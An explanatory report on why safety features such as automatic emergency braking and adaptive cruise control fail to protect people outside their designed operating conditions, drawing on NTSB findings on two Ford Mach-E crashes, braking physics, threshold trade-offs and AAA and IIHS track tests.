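# Why a safe AI product can cause harm when it is used beyond its designed limits

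## What an operating envelope is, and who builds, deploys and uses the product

An AI product can do what its makers built it to do and still leave people unprotected, because every such product works only under certain conditions. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking may stop by itself for a stationary vehicle when travelling at 25 mph, but may not brake at all for the same vehicle at 75 mph. At the higher speed, the car is outside the range in which the feature works, even though nothing in it has broken.

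Two crashes in 2024 followed this pattern. Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles on US highways, one at 74.7 mph and the other at 72.4 mph. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the system braked before impact, according to the cars' records. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was likely beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle.

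### Operating envelope and operational design domain

An *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which a maker has designed a product to work and has shown that it does. The conditions include speed, place, light, the type of object the product must recognise, the type of person using it and the length of use. A feature can stay switched on outside its envelope, for example at speeds where nobody has shown it to work. Ford's manual for the Mach-E gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles ahead, moving or stationary. Yet Ford told the NTSB that, at high speed and at night, it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it. The feature is therefore active over a wider range than its envelope, and a driver who reads only the manual will think the envelope is wider than it is.

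*Operational design domain* (ODD) is the engineering term for the written statement of those conditions. It comes from J3016, a standard for describing driving automation that SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued in 2014. The second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made ODD the preferred term for much of what the first had called a "driving mode", and allowed an ODD to include limits of geography, road, environment, traffic, speed and time. Other bodies mostly quote the definition in SAE International's 2018 edition, which says an ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a system, or one feature of it, including any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Its examples include a driverless vehicle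 confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on specified roads.

Two good products can have ODDs that barely overlap. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* contrasts a low-speed shuttle, which may run on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system limited to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. If each were used in the other's conditions, there would be no evidence that either was safe. The developer is responsible for producing that evidence. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, further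 restrictions may be needed.

Strictly speaking, automatic emergency braking has no ODD, because J3016 does not count it as driving automation. The international standard for writing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a trip. "Envelope" is a broader term that fits any product. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) notes that the same standard also has a term for the real-world conditions a system may encounter, the *target operational domain*. People get hurt when those conditions go beyond the ones the system was designed for.

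An operating envelope has several dimensions, and a drive can be within the limits on some but not others. For example, a Mach-E might be in hands-free mode at 70 mph, at night, on an approved highway, with an attentive driver, approaching a stationary car whose lights are off. The limits below come from the NTSB's description of the Mach-E.

| Dimension | Limit | This drive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hands-free mode runs up to 80 mph | Inside |
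| Road type | Hands-free mode runs only on certain mapped highways with entry and exit ramps | Inside |
| Light | Detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night | Outside |
| Object | Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles | Outside |
| User | The driver must watch the road at all times | Inside |

The limits also depend on one another, so no single speed describes the envelope. The 65 mph limit applies to stationary vehicles, not moving ones. The system stops detecting pedestrians and cyclists at 50 mph, so at 55 mph emergency braking is active for a van ahead but not for a cyclist.

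The idea has spread from cars to other industries. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom cite a 2025 German specification that defines the ODD for AI systems on railways. They argue that every AI application would benefit from defining one. Their example is a model that checks photographs for faulty welds. Experts set its acceptable conditions as a range of image brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of up to 5 millimetres in the part's position within the picture.

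The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (EASA, 2024) uses "operational domain" for the conditions for a whole system and "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the machine-learning component inside it. According to the agency, aviation engineers already recorded operating conditions, though less formally than AI requires. EASA (2026) has since suggested that national authorities also ask applicants what the system should *not* be used for.

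In medicine, the same idea is called the *intended use statement*. *How AI should be used in radiology* checked the statements of commercial products for six items: medical indication, body part, patient population, user, environment of use and operating principle. Patient population and body part help define the limits of a scan-reading program, roughly as road type and object do for a car.

None of these statements defines the limits exactly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain, so the model learns from examples instead. A limit written in terms of weather or altitude may then fail to match the limits of the model's training data. Experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand, early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions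 for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for deriving them from data. The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose AI models. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that these models have no defined envelope at all.

### Four car features, and which of them are for safety

*Forward collision warning* (FCW) uses a light or a sound to warn the driver of a likely crash ahead. On the Mach-E it uses both, and the driver cannot switch it off.

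*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts an imminent crash and the driver has not responded, or adds force when the driver brakes too gently. It needs stronger evidence than a warning does. According to the NTSB, the Mach-E's warning can respond to a moving object on radar data alone, but its emergency braking requires high confidence from camera and radar data combined.

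When the driver turns on *adaptive cruise control* (ACC), it holds the speed the driver has set and slows for traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's ACC ignores stationary vehicles. Ford chose that limit deliberately. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing (a *false activation*, or phantom braking) endangers the traffic behind.

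*Partial automation*, or Level 2 on SAE's scale from 0 to 5, both steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Ford's BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring with a *driver monitoring system*, a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. In its hands-free mode, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road.

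FCW and AEB are safety features, while ACC and Level 2 systems are conveniences. This distinction follows ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the current version of J3016. It defines an active safety system as one designed mainly to improve safety rather than comfort, convenience or general driver assistance. AEB acts only briefly during a hazard, so it falls outside the levels of automation, as do warnings. ACC works continuously and counts as Level 1. Ford states in its manual that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

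ACC and automatic emergency braking are separate systems. A Mach-E driver can switch off the emergency braking after starting the car, and BlueCruise will still run. A driver might miss the distinction because ACC also brakes automatically, many times in an ordinary journey, and the two kinds of braking feel much alike.

Engineers also use the word "failure" more narrowly than most people do. In J3016, a system failure is a malfunction, and the term excludes a temporary lapse by a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that results from an inherent design limitation. By this definition, adaptive cruise control that keeps driving towards a stopped car at 70 mph has not failed, because no part of it is broken. At these levels, the standard leaves the rest of the driving task to the driver. It includes a formal request to take over only from Level 3 upwards, where the system does all of the driving within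 its ODD. A Level 2 driver has to notice without such a request when the car reaches the edge of its operating envelope, which assumes that the driver knows where that edge is.

### Who builds, who deploys and who is exposed

The *developer* builds the system. The *deployer* puts it into use and decides where, how and by whom it is used. For a car, five parties share these roles or have closely related ones.

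A *component supplier* makes a part such as a radar unit, a camera or a digital map. BlueCruise, for example, relies on maps from an outside company. The supplier may know a part's limits in great detail but have little say over how fast the finished car will travel while relying on it.

The *car maker* combines the parts and sets the thresholds. It is the developer of the finished feature and very often also a deployer. Ford, for example, decides which highways are open to hands-free driving, caps hands-free speed at 80 mph and sells access by subscription. These are choices about use, and the company keeps making them after the car leaves the factory.

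A *fleet or rental operator* is a deployer that did not build the product. For driverless vehicles, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists what running a fleet may involve, from checking that each vehicle is ready to authorising trips and handling emergencies. A firm that rents out ordinary cars does much less, but it still chooses which features to provide, sometimes to a customer who has not read the manual. Hospitals are in a similar position when they buy software. *To buy or not to buy*, a set of guidelines for radiology departments, says buyers should ask what problem the product should solve, under what conditions, and what qualifications and training its users need.

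The *driver* is the user. At Level 2 that includes supervising the system, a job that manual driving does not contain.

A *bystander* is anyone exposed to the product who did not choose it, such as a pedestrian, a road worker or the occupant of another car. SAE International's categories of human user reasonably exclude bystanders, since they don't use the product, but they can still bear most of the harm. Three people died in the two Ford crashes, all drivers of the stationary vehicles, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

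Because building and deploying a product are distinct roles, they can be judged separately. A product is *ethically built* when its developer has tested it honestly, knows its limits and has taken care not to harm the people it will affect, including bystanders. It is *unethically deployed* when someone offers it or uses it where they know, or should know, that it does not protect people. The same company can build a product ethically and deploy it unethically. Deployers who should have known are still to blame if they did not ask, though their legal liability is a separate question.

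The two judgements are not always easy to separate. Ford's 65 mph cut-off is a reasoned choice between two dangers, and on its own it suggests careful building. But the NTSB found that the owner's manual, despite its general warnings about ACC, does not specifically state that the system will not slow for stationary vehicles above that speed. It is debatable whether this omission is a fault in how the product was built or in how it was deployed. Either way, the developer did not pass on information that the driver needed.

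### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and malicious use

*Intended use* is use for the stated purpose and within the stated limits, such as hands-free driving on an approved highway with eyes on the road. *Foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose or those limits that a reasonable maker could have predicted, such as reading a phone on the same highway because the car seems to be driving well. *Malicious use* is an attempt to cause harm, for example by tampering with a car's sensors.

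This report leaves out malicious use because, as Khlaaf argues, safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to stop hostile agents or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system. The two therefore use different methods, and a company can be good at one and poor at the other.

It includes foreseeable misuse, which in cars most commonly takes the form of *overreliance*, or trusting a system to handle situations that it cannot. Makers had reason to expect this. In 2016, SAE International described driver monitoring as a likely countermeasure to misuse or abuse, and expressly included over-reliance due to complacency. Ten years later, the NTSB found overreliance in both of the Ford crashes.

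A product can, however, leave its operating envelope without being misused. The attentive driver in the table above is on an approved road, below the speed limit for hands-free driving, watching the road, and has followed every instruction. The car is still outside its envelope because another car has stopped in the lane.

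## Theory: why protection fails outside the design range

### "Safe" as a conditional claim

A developer who calls a product safe is claiming that the risk of harm is low provided that people use the product inside its operating envelope. The supporting evidence also comes from inside the envelope, so it sets no upper limit on the risk outside. That risk might be modest, but nobody has shown that it is.

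According to the NTSB, the 2022 Mustang Mach-E's warning and emergency braking performed well in tests by three leading safety organisations, but none of them tested cars approaching a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph. The good results are therefore consistent with the same model failing to brake at 74 mph.

How much the condition matters depends on how often people break it. Let q be the share of use outside the envelope, r_in the risk per mile inside it, and r_out the risk per mile outside it. The total risk per mile, R, is then:

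R = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out

As a hypothetical example, if the risk is 1 inside the envelope and 20 outside it, and 5% of miles fall outside, then R = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95. The real risk is nearly double what tests inside the envelope would suggest, and slightly more than half of it comes from the 5% of miles outside.

With the same numbers, R falls to 1.475 whether the developer halves the risk inside the envelope or the deployer halves the use outside it, from 5% of miles to 2.5%. Halving an already low risk may take years of engineering, while halving q may take only a speed cap or a shorter list of approved roads. The developer's tests measure r_in but not q, which depends on where and how people use the product. The deployer has more say over that.

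The formula is a simplification because r_out averages over very different conditions. For example, a dry afternoon at 55 mph and a dark night at 75 mph might both count as outside the design range.

### Braking distance and speed

For cars, r_out climbs steeply with speed, and part of the reason is simple physics. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of:

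d = v² / 2a

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the braking distance, but the range of the car's sensors stays the same. Above some speed, the car can't stop within the distance at which its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle.

The table applies the formula to a range of speeds. It uses two NTSB assumptions: a deceleration of 1 g (about 32 feet per second, every second), which cars like the Mach-E can typically reach on a dry, level road, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up to full force. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out any slowing during those 0.2 seconds.

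| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | about 28 feet | 0.8 seconds before impact |
| 45 mph | about 81 feet | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| 62 mph | about 146 feet | 1.6 seconds before impact |
| 75 mph | about 210 feet | 1.9 seconds before impact |
| 90 mph | about 297 feet | 2.3 seconds before impact |

The faster car has to commit to braking earlier and from further away, while the other vehicle still has time to move off or change lanes. This also assumes good conditions. Mihalascu points out in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that the system cannot create tyre grip. If a wet road halves the grip, the car at 62 mph needs about 275 feet to stop.

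The NTSB started a worked example at 62 mph because of a new US standard from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead in track tests at up to about 62 mph, and requires their emergency braking to operate at up to about 90 mph. Between those two speeds, the brakes must come on, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car.

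Suppose, then, that a car is just good enough to meet the standard. At 62 mph it covers 90.9 feet per second, so it travels 18 feet while the brakes build up and another 128 feet while they stop it. It must begin braking about 146 feet from the obstacle. Now suppose that the same car approaches at 74 mph and begins braking at the same point. It will still be moving when it reaches the obstacle, at a speed of:

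v_impact = √(v² − 2ad)

Here *v* is 108.5 feet per second. If the brakes have no effect during the 0.2-second build-up, the car travels 22 feet before slowing, which leaves 124 feet for braking and gives an impact at about 42 mph. If the braking force instead rises steadily over the 0.2 seconds, the impact comes at about 38 mph. The NTSB estimates about 39 mph. By all three estimates, an extra 12 mph at the start turns a near miss into a crash at around 40 mph.

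Even so, late braking greatly reduces the risk of serious injury. The NTSB puts the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Its source, *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (Doecke, Baldock and colleagues, 2020), fitted risk curves to 1,274 vehicles in US crashes, using impact speeds from the vehicles' own recorders. On those curves, the risk of serious injury reaches 1% at about 42 mph for rear impacts and about 40 mph for frontal ones, so the exact treatment of the brake build-up hardly matters here. NHTSA, which drew injury curves from the same crash database, warned that it contains relatively more severe crashes, so the percentages may be too high. That bias would not account for the gap between 76% and under 1%.

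In the two Ford crashes, the cars did not brake at all, for reasons related to detection. If stopping distance were the only problem, protection would decrease gradually as speed rose, and a car at 74 mph would brake too late to stop but early enough to save lives.

### The trade-off between missed obstacles and false braking

A car's radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. Closing speed helps the radar distinguish a moving car from its surroundings, but the gap to a stopped car closes at the same speed as the gap to the sign above it or the bridge beyond it. Height would tell them apart, but *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains that a radar's small vertical opening angle makes it hard to judge whether the car could drive underneath an object. The paper cites a driving campaign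 by the company comma.ai in which overhead structures triggered two of the ten automatic brakings that occurred without any action by the driver. Dips in the road and echoes off roadside structures can also produce false obstacles.

A camera can help determine whether an obstacle is real, though less well at long range or in the dark. The software combines the evidence into a confidence score and brakes when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the car brakes for more real obstacles but also for more that aren't there.

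An experimental system in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) illustrates the effect of a low threshold. It braked in all 33 staged sessions with a real threat, but also in all three sessions with none. Three sessions are far too few to estimate a rate of false braking, and the system did better in ordinary driving, where reviewers confirmed a real obstacle in each of the 29 sessions in which it braked. Raising the threshold should greatly reduce false braking, but the system would then miss some real threats, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many misses to accept.

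Stopped cars are rare on a motorway, which pushes that decision towards a high threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a car passes 10,000 harmless signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane. At a low threshold, it brakes for 95% of stopped vehicles and one in 1,000 harmless structures, so it brakes falsely ten times for every stopped vehicle it meets. At a high threshold, it brakes for only 20% of stopped vehicles but only one in 100,000 harmless structures, so it brakes falsely once for every ten stopped vehicles it meets.

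Moving from the low threshold to the high one results in 0.75 fewer correct brakings and 9.9 fewer false ones per stopped vehicle. This reduces total harm if a false emergency stop in fast traffic causes, on average, more than about 8% of the harm that a correct one prevents. An engineer could reasonably believe that it does and choose the high threshold, although the car would then brake for only one stopped vehicle in five.

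The 65 mph cut-off in Ford's cruise control takes this reasoning as far as it will go. (NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the figure as 62 mph.)

Railway engineers face the same choice. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposes plotting the distance at which a train detects obstacles against the number of false detections per hour. It cites a project that suggested a minimum standard of no more than one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours. The limit for the horn can be much looser, because a needless blast does not delay trains.

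The right threshold therefore depends on how harmful a false activation is, and designers can change that. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes emergency braking tuned for extremely few false activations, which means it misses more cars. It is switched on only at low speeds, where braking for nothing is less dangerous. The paper proposes a gentler system that limits how abruptly the braking builds up. A false activation would then not jolt the driver or surprise the one behind, so the designer could lower the threshold and leave the system on at high speed. Better sensors also help, because they reduce both false activations and missed cars.

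Carmakers and NHTSA have argued over how severe the trade-off is. In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, joined Toyota and Volkswagen in asking the agency to soften its new standard. Toyota argued that high test speeds would force cars to brake before anyone could know what the driver ahead intended, causing more false braking and rear-end crashes. NHTSA called such claims largely speculative. It said that the companies had no data showing that false braking would increase, that the standard already included two tests for it, and that the standard's estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs.

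Neither side had enough data on false braking. NHTSA acknowledged that there was too little data to say how often it occurs, and assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. That assumption is optimistic unless sensors improve, because a car stopping from a higher speed must decide to brake earlier and from further away. The carmakers used simulations to show that a driver following behind might not react in time to a false stop, but they did not show that false stops would become more common.

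The agency has since moved some way towards the industry's position, proposing in November 2026 to delay the standard for most manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and requests data on false braking. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The new test results support the carmakers' complaint that the standard is hard to meet, but they do not show that meeting it would cause more false braking.

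### Three routes to harm

A product used outside its design range can harm people by failing to act when the user expects it to, by changing how people behave, or by doing the wrong thing.

In the simplest case, the product fails to act, as when a car does not brake although the driver assumed it would. NHTSA found this pattern when it reviewed reports about Ford vehicles that had not crashed. Owners often wrote that adaptive cruise control had unexpectedly kept its speed behind a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard or the emergency system intervened.

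A maker might object that a feature that does nothing leaves nobody worse off, since a car with no emergency braking would not have braked at 74 mph either. This is correct if the driver watches the road exactly as before, because r_out is then the same as the risk of driving in those conditions without the feature. The driver may feel misled, and may have paid for protection that was not there, but the feature has not made a crash more likely.

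People do not behave exactly as before once they have a safety feature. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one feels better protected, for example by driving faster or following more closely. A driver who does this knowingly gives up some of the added safety for speed or convenience. Overreliance has a similar effect, but the driver does not notice taking a risk. In both cases the feature changes how the driver behaves, and the change carries over into conditions in which the feature does nothing.

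Another invented example shows how this can go unnoticed. Imagine 100 crashes among drivers without the feature, 95 in conditions it could handle and five in conditions it could not. The feature prevents half of the crashes it can handle, but drivers who have it pay less attention and miss 30% more hazards everywhere. Crashes therefore fall from 95 to about 62 in the conditions it can handle and rise from 5 to 6.5 in the others. The total drops by almost a third, so the feature looks like a success, and overall it is. But a person stranded in a motorway lane, who gets none of the benefit, is 30% more likely to be hit than if no car had the feature.

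The 30% is made up, and the real figure can come only from driving records. But there is reason to think that attention slips in conditions where the sensors are weak. The NTSB cites research that drivers may disengage in situations they consider less risky, and an empty motorway at night can easily seem less risky. People are also bad at spotting what they do not expect. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, described by the NTSB, only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and participants who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

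A driver who looks up late has little time left. Horrey and Wickens tested drivers in a simulator without automation, presenting a hazard about 2.5 seconds from impact just after the drivers looked back at the road. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds inside the car, drivers took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After a two-second response, a car at 75 mph that needs 1.9 seconds to avoid a stopped vehicle by braking would have about half a second left.

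The objection does not apply when the product takes a wrong action. Phantom braking is the standard example. According to NHTSA, carmakers have recalled vehicles because it might cause a rear-end crash. A higher threshold for acting makes this kind of harm rarer, but the product then fails to act more often.

Adaptive cruise control does not fit neatly into either category. When it fails to respond to a stopped car, it is still doing something, because it keeps holding the speed the driver chose. Without cruise control, the car would at least begin to slow down if the driver's foot slipped off the accelerator.

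### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for more than two decades that people should expect accidents in which every part works as intended. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson told the trade magazine Control, adding that the problems lie in the system's design and how its parts interact.

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that begins when something breaks, so they try to prevent the next one by making parts more reliable or adding spares. Leveson argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that this approach is of limited use in dealing with software errors, complex human decisions and the way organisations work. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), described in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), treats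 safety as an *emergent* property, meaning one that belongs to the whole system in use and to no single part. The engineer's task then shifts from preventing failures to enforcing limits on how the system behaves, as Leveson put it in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024).

For a partly automated car, one such limit might be that the car always travels slowly enough for the machine or the driver to stop it for an obstacle ahead. Several parts of the Mach-E helped enforce this limit, but it could still be broken. Above the cut-off speed, cruise control relied on the driver to avoid stationary objects, but the driver monitoring system gave its first alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds. At 75 mph, a car covers 550 feet in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Each setting has some rationale on its own, since constant alerts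 annoy drivers and false braking endangers them, but together the settings leave a stopped car unprotected.

One can push the argument too far. If safety belongs only to the whole system, and the system includes every road and driver, nobody can ever finish testing it. NHTSA makes a similar point about false braking when it says that no one could list every situation a car might meet. Tests of single features also remain useful. The NTSB accepts that collision warning and emergency braking reduce crashes, and engineers learned much of that by studying those features separately. A supplier could even use Leveson's view as an excuse, by arguing that a radar unit is neither safe nor unsafe until someone puts it in a car. Leveson's emphasis on enforcement partly answers this, because someone has to enforce a limit on behaviour, and one can ask who that is.

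The theory also predicts that the problem tends to grow after a product goes on sale. In Leveson's model, as course notes from MIT present it, organisations drift towards high risk when under pressure to cut costs and raise output. A maker might allow a feature on more roads because customers ask for it, or a fleet might extend its hours into the night. In the risk formula, each step raises q unless someone has first shown that the product works in the new conditions.

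## Track tests: how automatic braking performs as speed rises

Engineers usually use track tests to show that automatic emergency braking works in new conditions. An engineer drives at a dummy vehicle without touching the brake, and instruments record when the car warns the driver, when it brakes and how fast it is moving if it hits the dummy. The target, road and light stay the same from run to run, so the engineer can raise the speed in steps and find the speed at which protection ends for that car and that target.

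A track test cannot measure how often drivers meet a stopped vehicle at that speed, which is part of q in the risk formula. It also shows little about how drivers behave, because the test driver knows where the target is and has instructions not to brake. Someone on an ordinary road might brake early, or might be reading a message because the car has always stopped before.

### Six cars and a stationary target

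The American motoring association AAA drove six cars at a stationary dummy hatchback and published the result of every run in *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024). It compared 2017 or 2018 versions of three mid-sized SUVs (the Jeep Grand Cherokee, Nissan Rogue and Subaru Outback) with their 2024 versions. Drivers held a steady speed until the warning came, then lifted off the accelerator and left the braking to the car. To keep the comparison fair, AAA gave the older cars new tyres and brakes and updated their software.

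Each car made five runs at 12, 25 and 35 mph. Cars that never hit the dummy at 35 mph went on to 45 mph, and those that never hit it at 45 mph went on to 55 mph. The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided a crash.

| Car | 12 mph | 25 mph | 35 mph | 45 mph | 55 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Jeep | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 2018 Nissan | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
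| 2018 Subaru | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (driver aborted 4) |
| 2024 Jeep | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 2024 Nissan | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 (driver aborted both) |
| 2024 Subaru | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At up to 35 mph, the 2024 cars avoided the dummy in all 45 runs, while the older cars avoided it in 23 of 45. All of the improvement came from the Jeep and the Nissan, because the 2018 Subaru already had a perfect record at those speeds. In an earlier AAA test, four 2022 cars avoided a crash in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph, but they were different models, so the two tests don't establish a steady trend.

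AAA's public summary, *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*, reports that three of four vehicles avoided a crash at 45 mph. These were the 2018 Subaru and two of the three 2024 models.

Counting crashes is also a poor way to compare the 2024 Jeep and Nissan. At 45 mph, the Jeep hit the dummy in all five runs, but never at more than 5 mph. The Nissan avoided it every time, though it twice stopped with about two inches to spare. At 55 mph, the Nissan gave no warning and did not brake. The driver swerved, restarted the car and tried again, with the same result. The Jeep was not tested at 55 mph because of its light impacts at 45 mph, so its performance at the higher speed is unknown.

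The 2024 Subaru hit the dummy in all five runs at 55 mph, at impact speeds of 8 to 29 mph. In three of the runs, it started braking more than 150 feet away. A car at 55 mph needs about 117 feet to stop with full braking, so weak brakes do not explain the collisions. The Subaru still hit the dummy in those runs, at 8, 12 and 21 mph, because it slowed at only about half the rate of full braking. In the other two runs, it started braking too late to stop before the dummy. The software may have taken too long to classify the obstacle as real with enough confidence, but AAA did not investigate the cause. In the Nissan, a deliberate cut-off for stationary objects, like the one in Ford's cruise control, would look the same from outside as a sensor that missed the dummy.

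Drivers aborted six of the 12 runs at 55 mph to avoid a dangerous impact. Some of those cars might have braked at the last moment, so the runs don't show how hard the cars would have hit.

Five successes in five runs don't rule out a high failure rate. A car that fails 45% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about once in every 20 sets of five, since 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05. The 45 successes together are stronger evidence, because a car with a failure rate above about 6% would be unlikely to pass 45 equally difficult runs. But a run at 12 mph is much easier than one at 35 mph, and every run used the same flat, straight track and the same dummy.

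A good result at one speed may not hold at a higher one. At 12 mph, the 2018 Nissan did far better than the 2017 Jeep, but at 25 mph the Jeep avoided two crashes and the Nissan none. The three 2024 models had identical records up to 35 mph but quite different ones above it, so testing only up to 35 mph would have made them look equally good.

A collision warning should give the driver time to act when automatic braking falls short. But at 35 mph, the 2024 Jeep and Nissan both warned less than two seconds before impact, and distracted drivers in Horrey and Wickens's simulator needed about two seconds to respond. The Nissan's warning came at almost the same moment as its braking. The Subaru warned more than three seconds before impact at the same speed, so an earlier warning was technically possible.

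### How test speeds shaped the cars

For years, the best-known US ratings of automatic braking tested it only at town speeds. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, introduced its test in 2013, with runs at 12 and 25 mph towards a stopped vehicle. It soon required a passing result for its safety awards. According to IIHS (2022), the aim was to get working systems into cars, and its early research had found that the systems that did best at those speeds also did best at higher ones.

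In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles, but the standard they had to meet was low. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. By AAA's figures, the 2018 Nissan's braking would have qualified even though the car hit the dummy in every run at 25 mph, because it slowed by at least 11 mph each time.

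By the end of 2022, every vehicle in the IIHS test earned the top rating of "superior", so the rating no longer helped buyers choose between cars or gave makers a reason to improve them. David Kidd, a scientist at the institute, compared the test with federal records of rear-end crashes from 2016 to 2019. Only about 3% of all the crashes, and 1% of the fatal ones, resembled the test and happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less. Nearly 70% of the fatal crashes happened where the limit was 55 mph or more. The records do not include travel speeds, so Kidd used speed limits and checked them against data recorders from a sample of crashed vehicles. In that sample, the striking vehicles had been travelling 2 mph below the limit on average.

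Carmakers still built systems that could do more than the slow test required. The 2018 Subaru could avoid a stationary car at 45 mph, although IIHS tested at no more than 25 mph. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tested at up to 80 km/h (about 50 mph), which gave companies that sell worldwide another reason to aim higher. IIHS also found that automatic braking was preventing crashes on real roads at speeds above those it tested. But buyers could not tell which of the cars rated "superior" would prevent crashes at those higher speeds.

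The institute then replaced its test with one at 31, 37 and 43 mph, using a dummy car, a dummy motorcycle and a real semitrailer. A car earns two-thirds of the possible points for slowing down and the rest for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the expected impact. In the first round, IIHS (2024) rated only three of ten small SUVs good or acceptable. Ten months later, IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reported that 22 of 30 vehicles had earned one of those ratings.

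| Rating | April 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 16 |
| Acceptable | 2 | 6 |
| Marginal | 3 | 1 |
| Poor | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 30 |

The institute credits carmakers with rapid progress, and progress probably explains some of the increase. But the figures do not show any particular model improving, because the only model in both rounds, the Subaru Forester, was rated good both times. The 2024 round consisted of small SUVs, while the 2025 round included two BMWs, a Cadillac and a Mercedes, and counted the Acura MDX based only on an optional system. In December 2026, IIHS said again that manufacturers had responded to the test, but it gave no newer pass rate.

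The type of target mattered as well as the speed. Every vehicle with a good rating in 2025 stopped for the dummy car in all trials, including those at 43 mph. The motorcycle target was harder to avoid. All the vehicles with acceptable ratings hit it in the 43 mph trials, some while still going more than 25 mph, and all those with poor ratings hit it even in the 31 mph trials. A driver can't tell from seeing the car stop for other cars that it might hit a motorcycle, whose rider has little protection.

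For the semitrailer, IIHS tests only whether the car warns its driver, and the test driver steers away before impact. A good rating therefore doesn't show that the car will brake by itself for a semitrailer. According to IIHS, more than 400 people a year die in rear-end crashes with semitrailers in the United States.

Even the faster test leaves out most fatal rear-end crashes. Before the institute adopted it, Kidd estimated that testing up to 45 mph would be relevant to 43% of police-reported rear-end crashes but only 12% of fatal ones.

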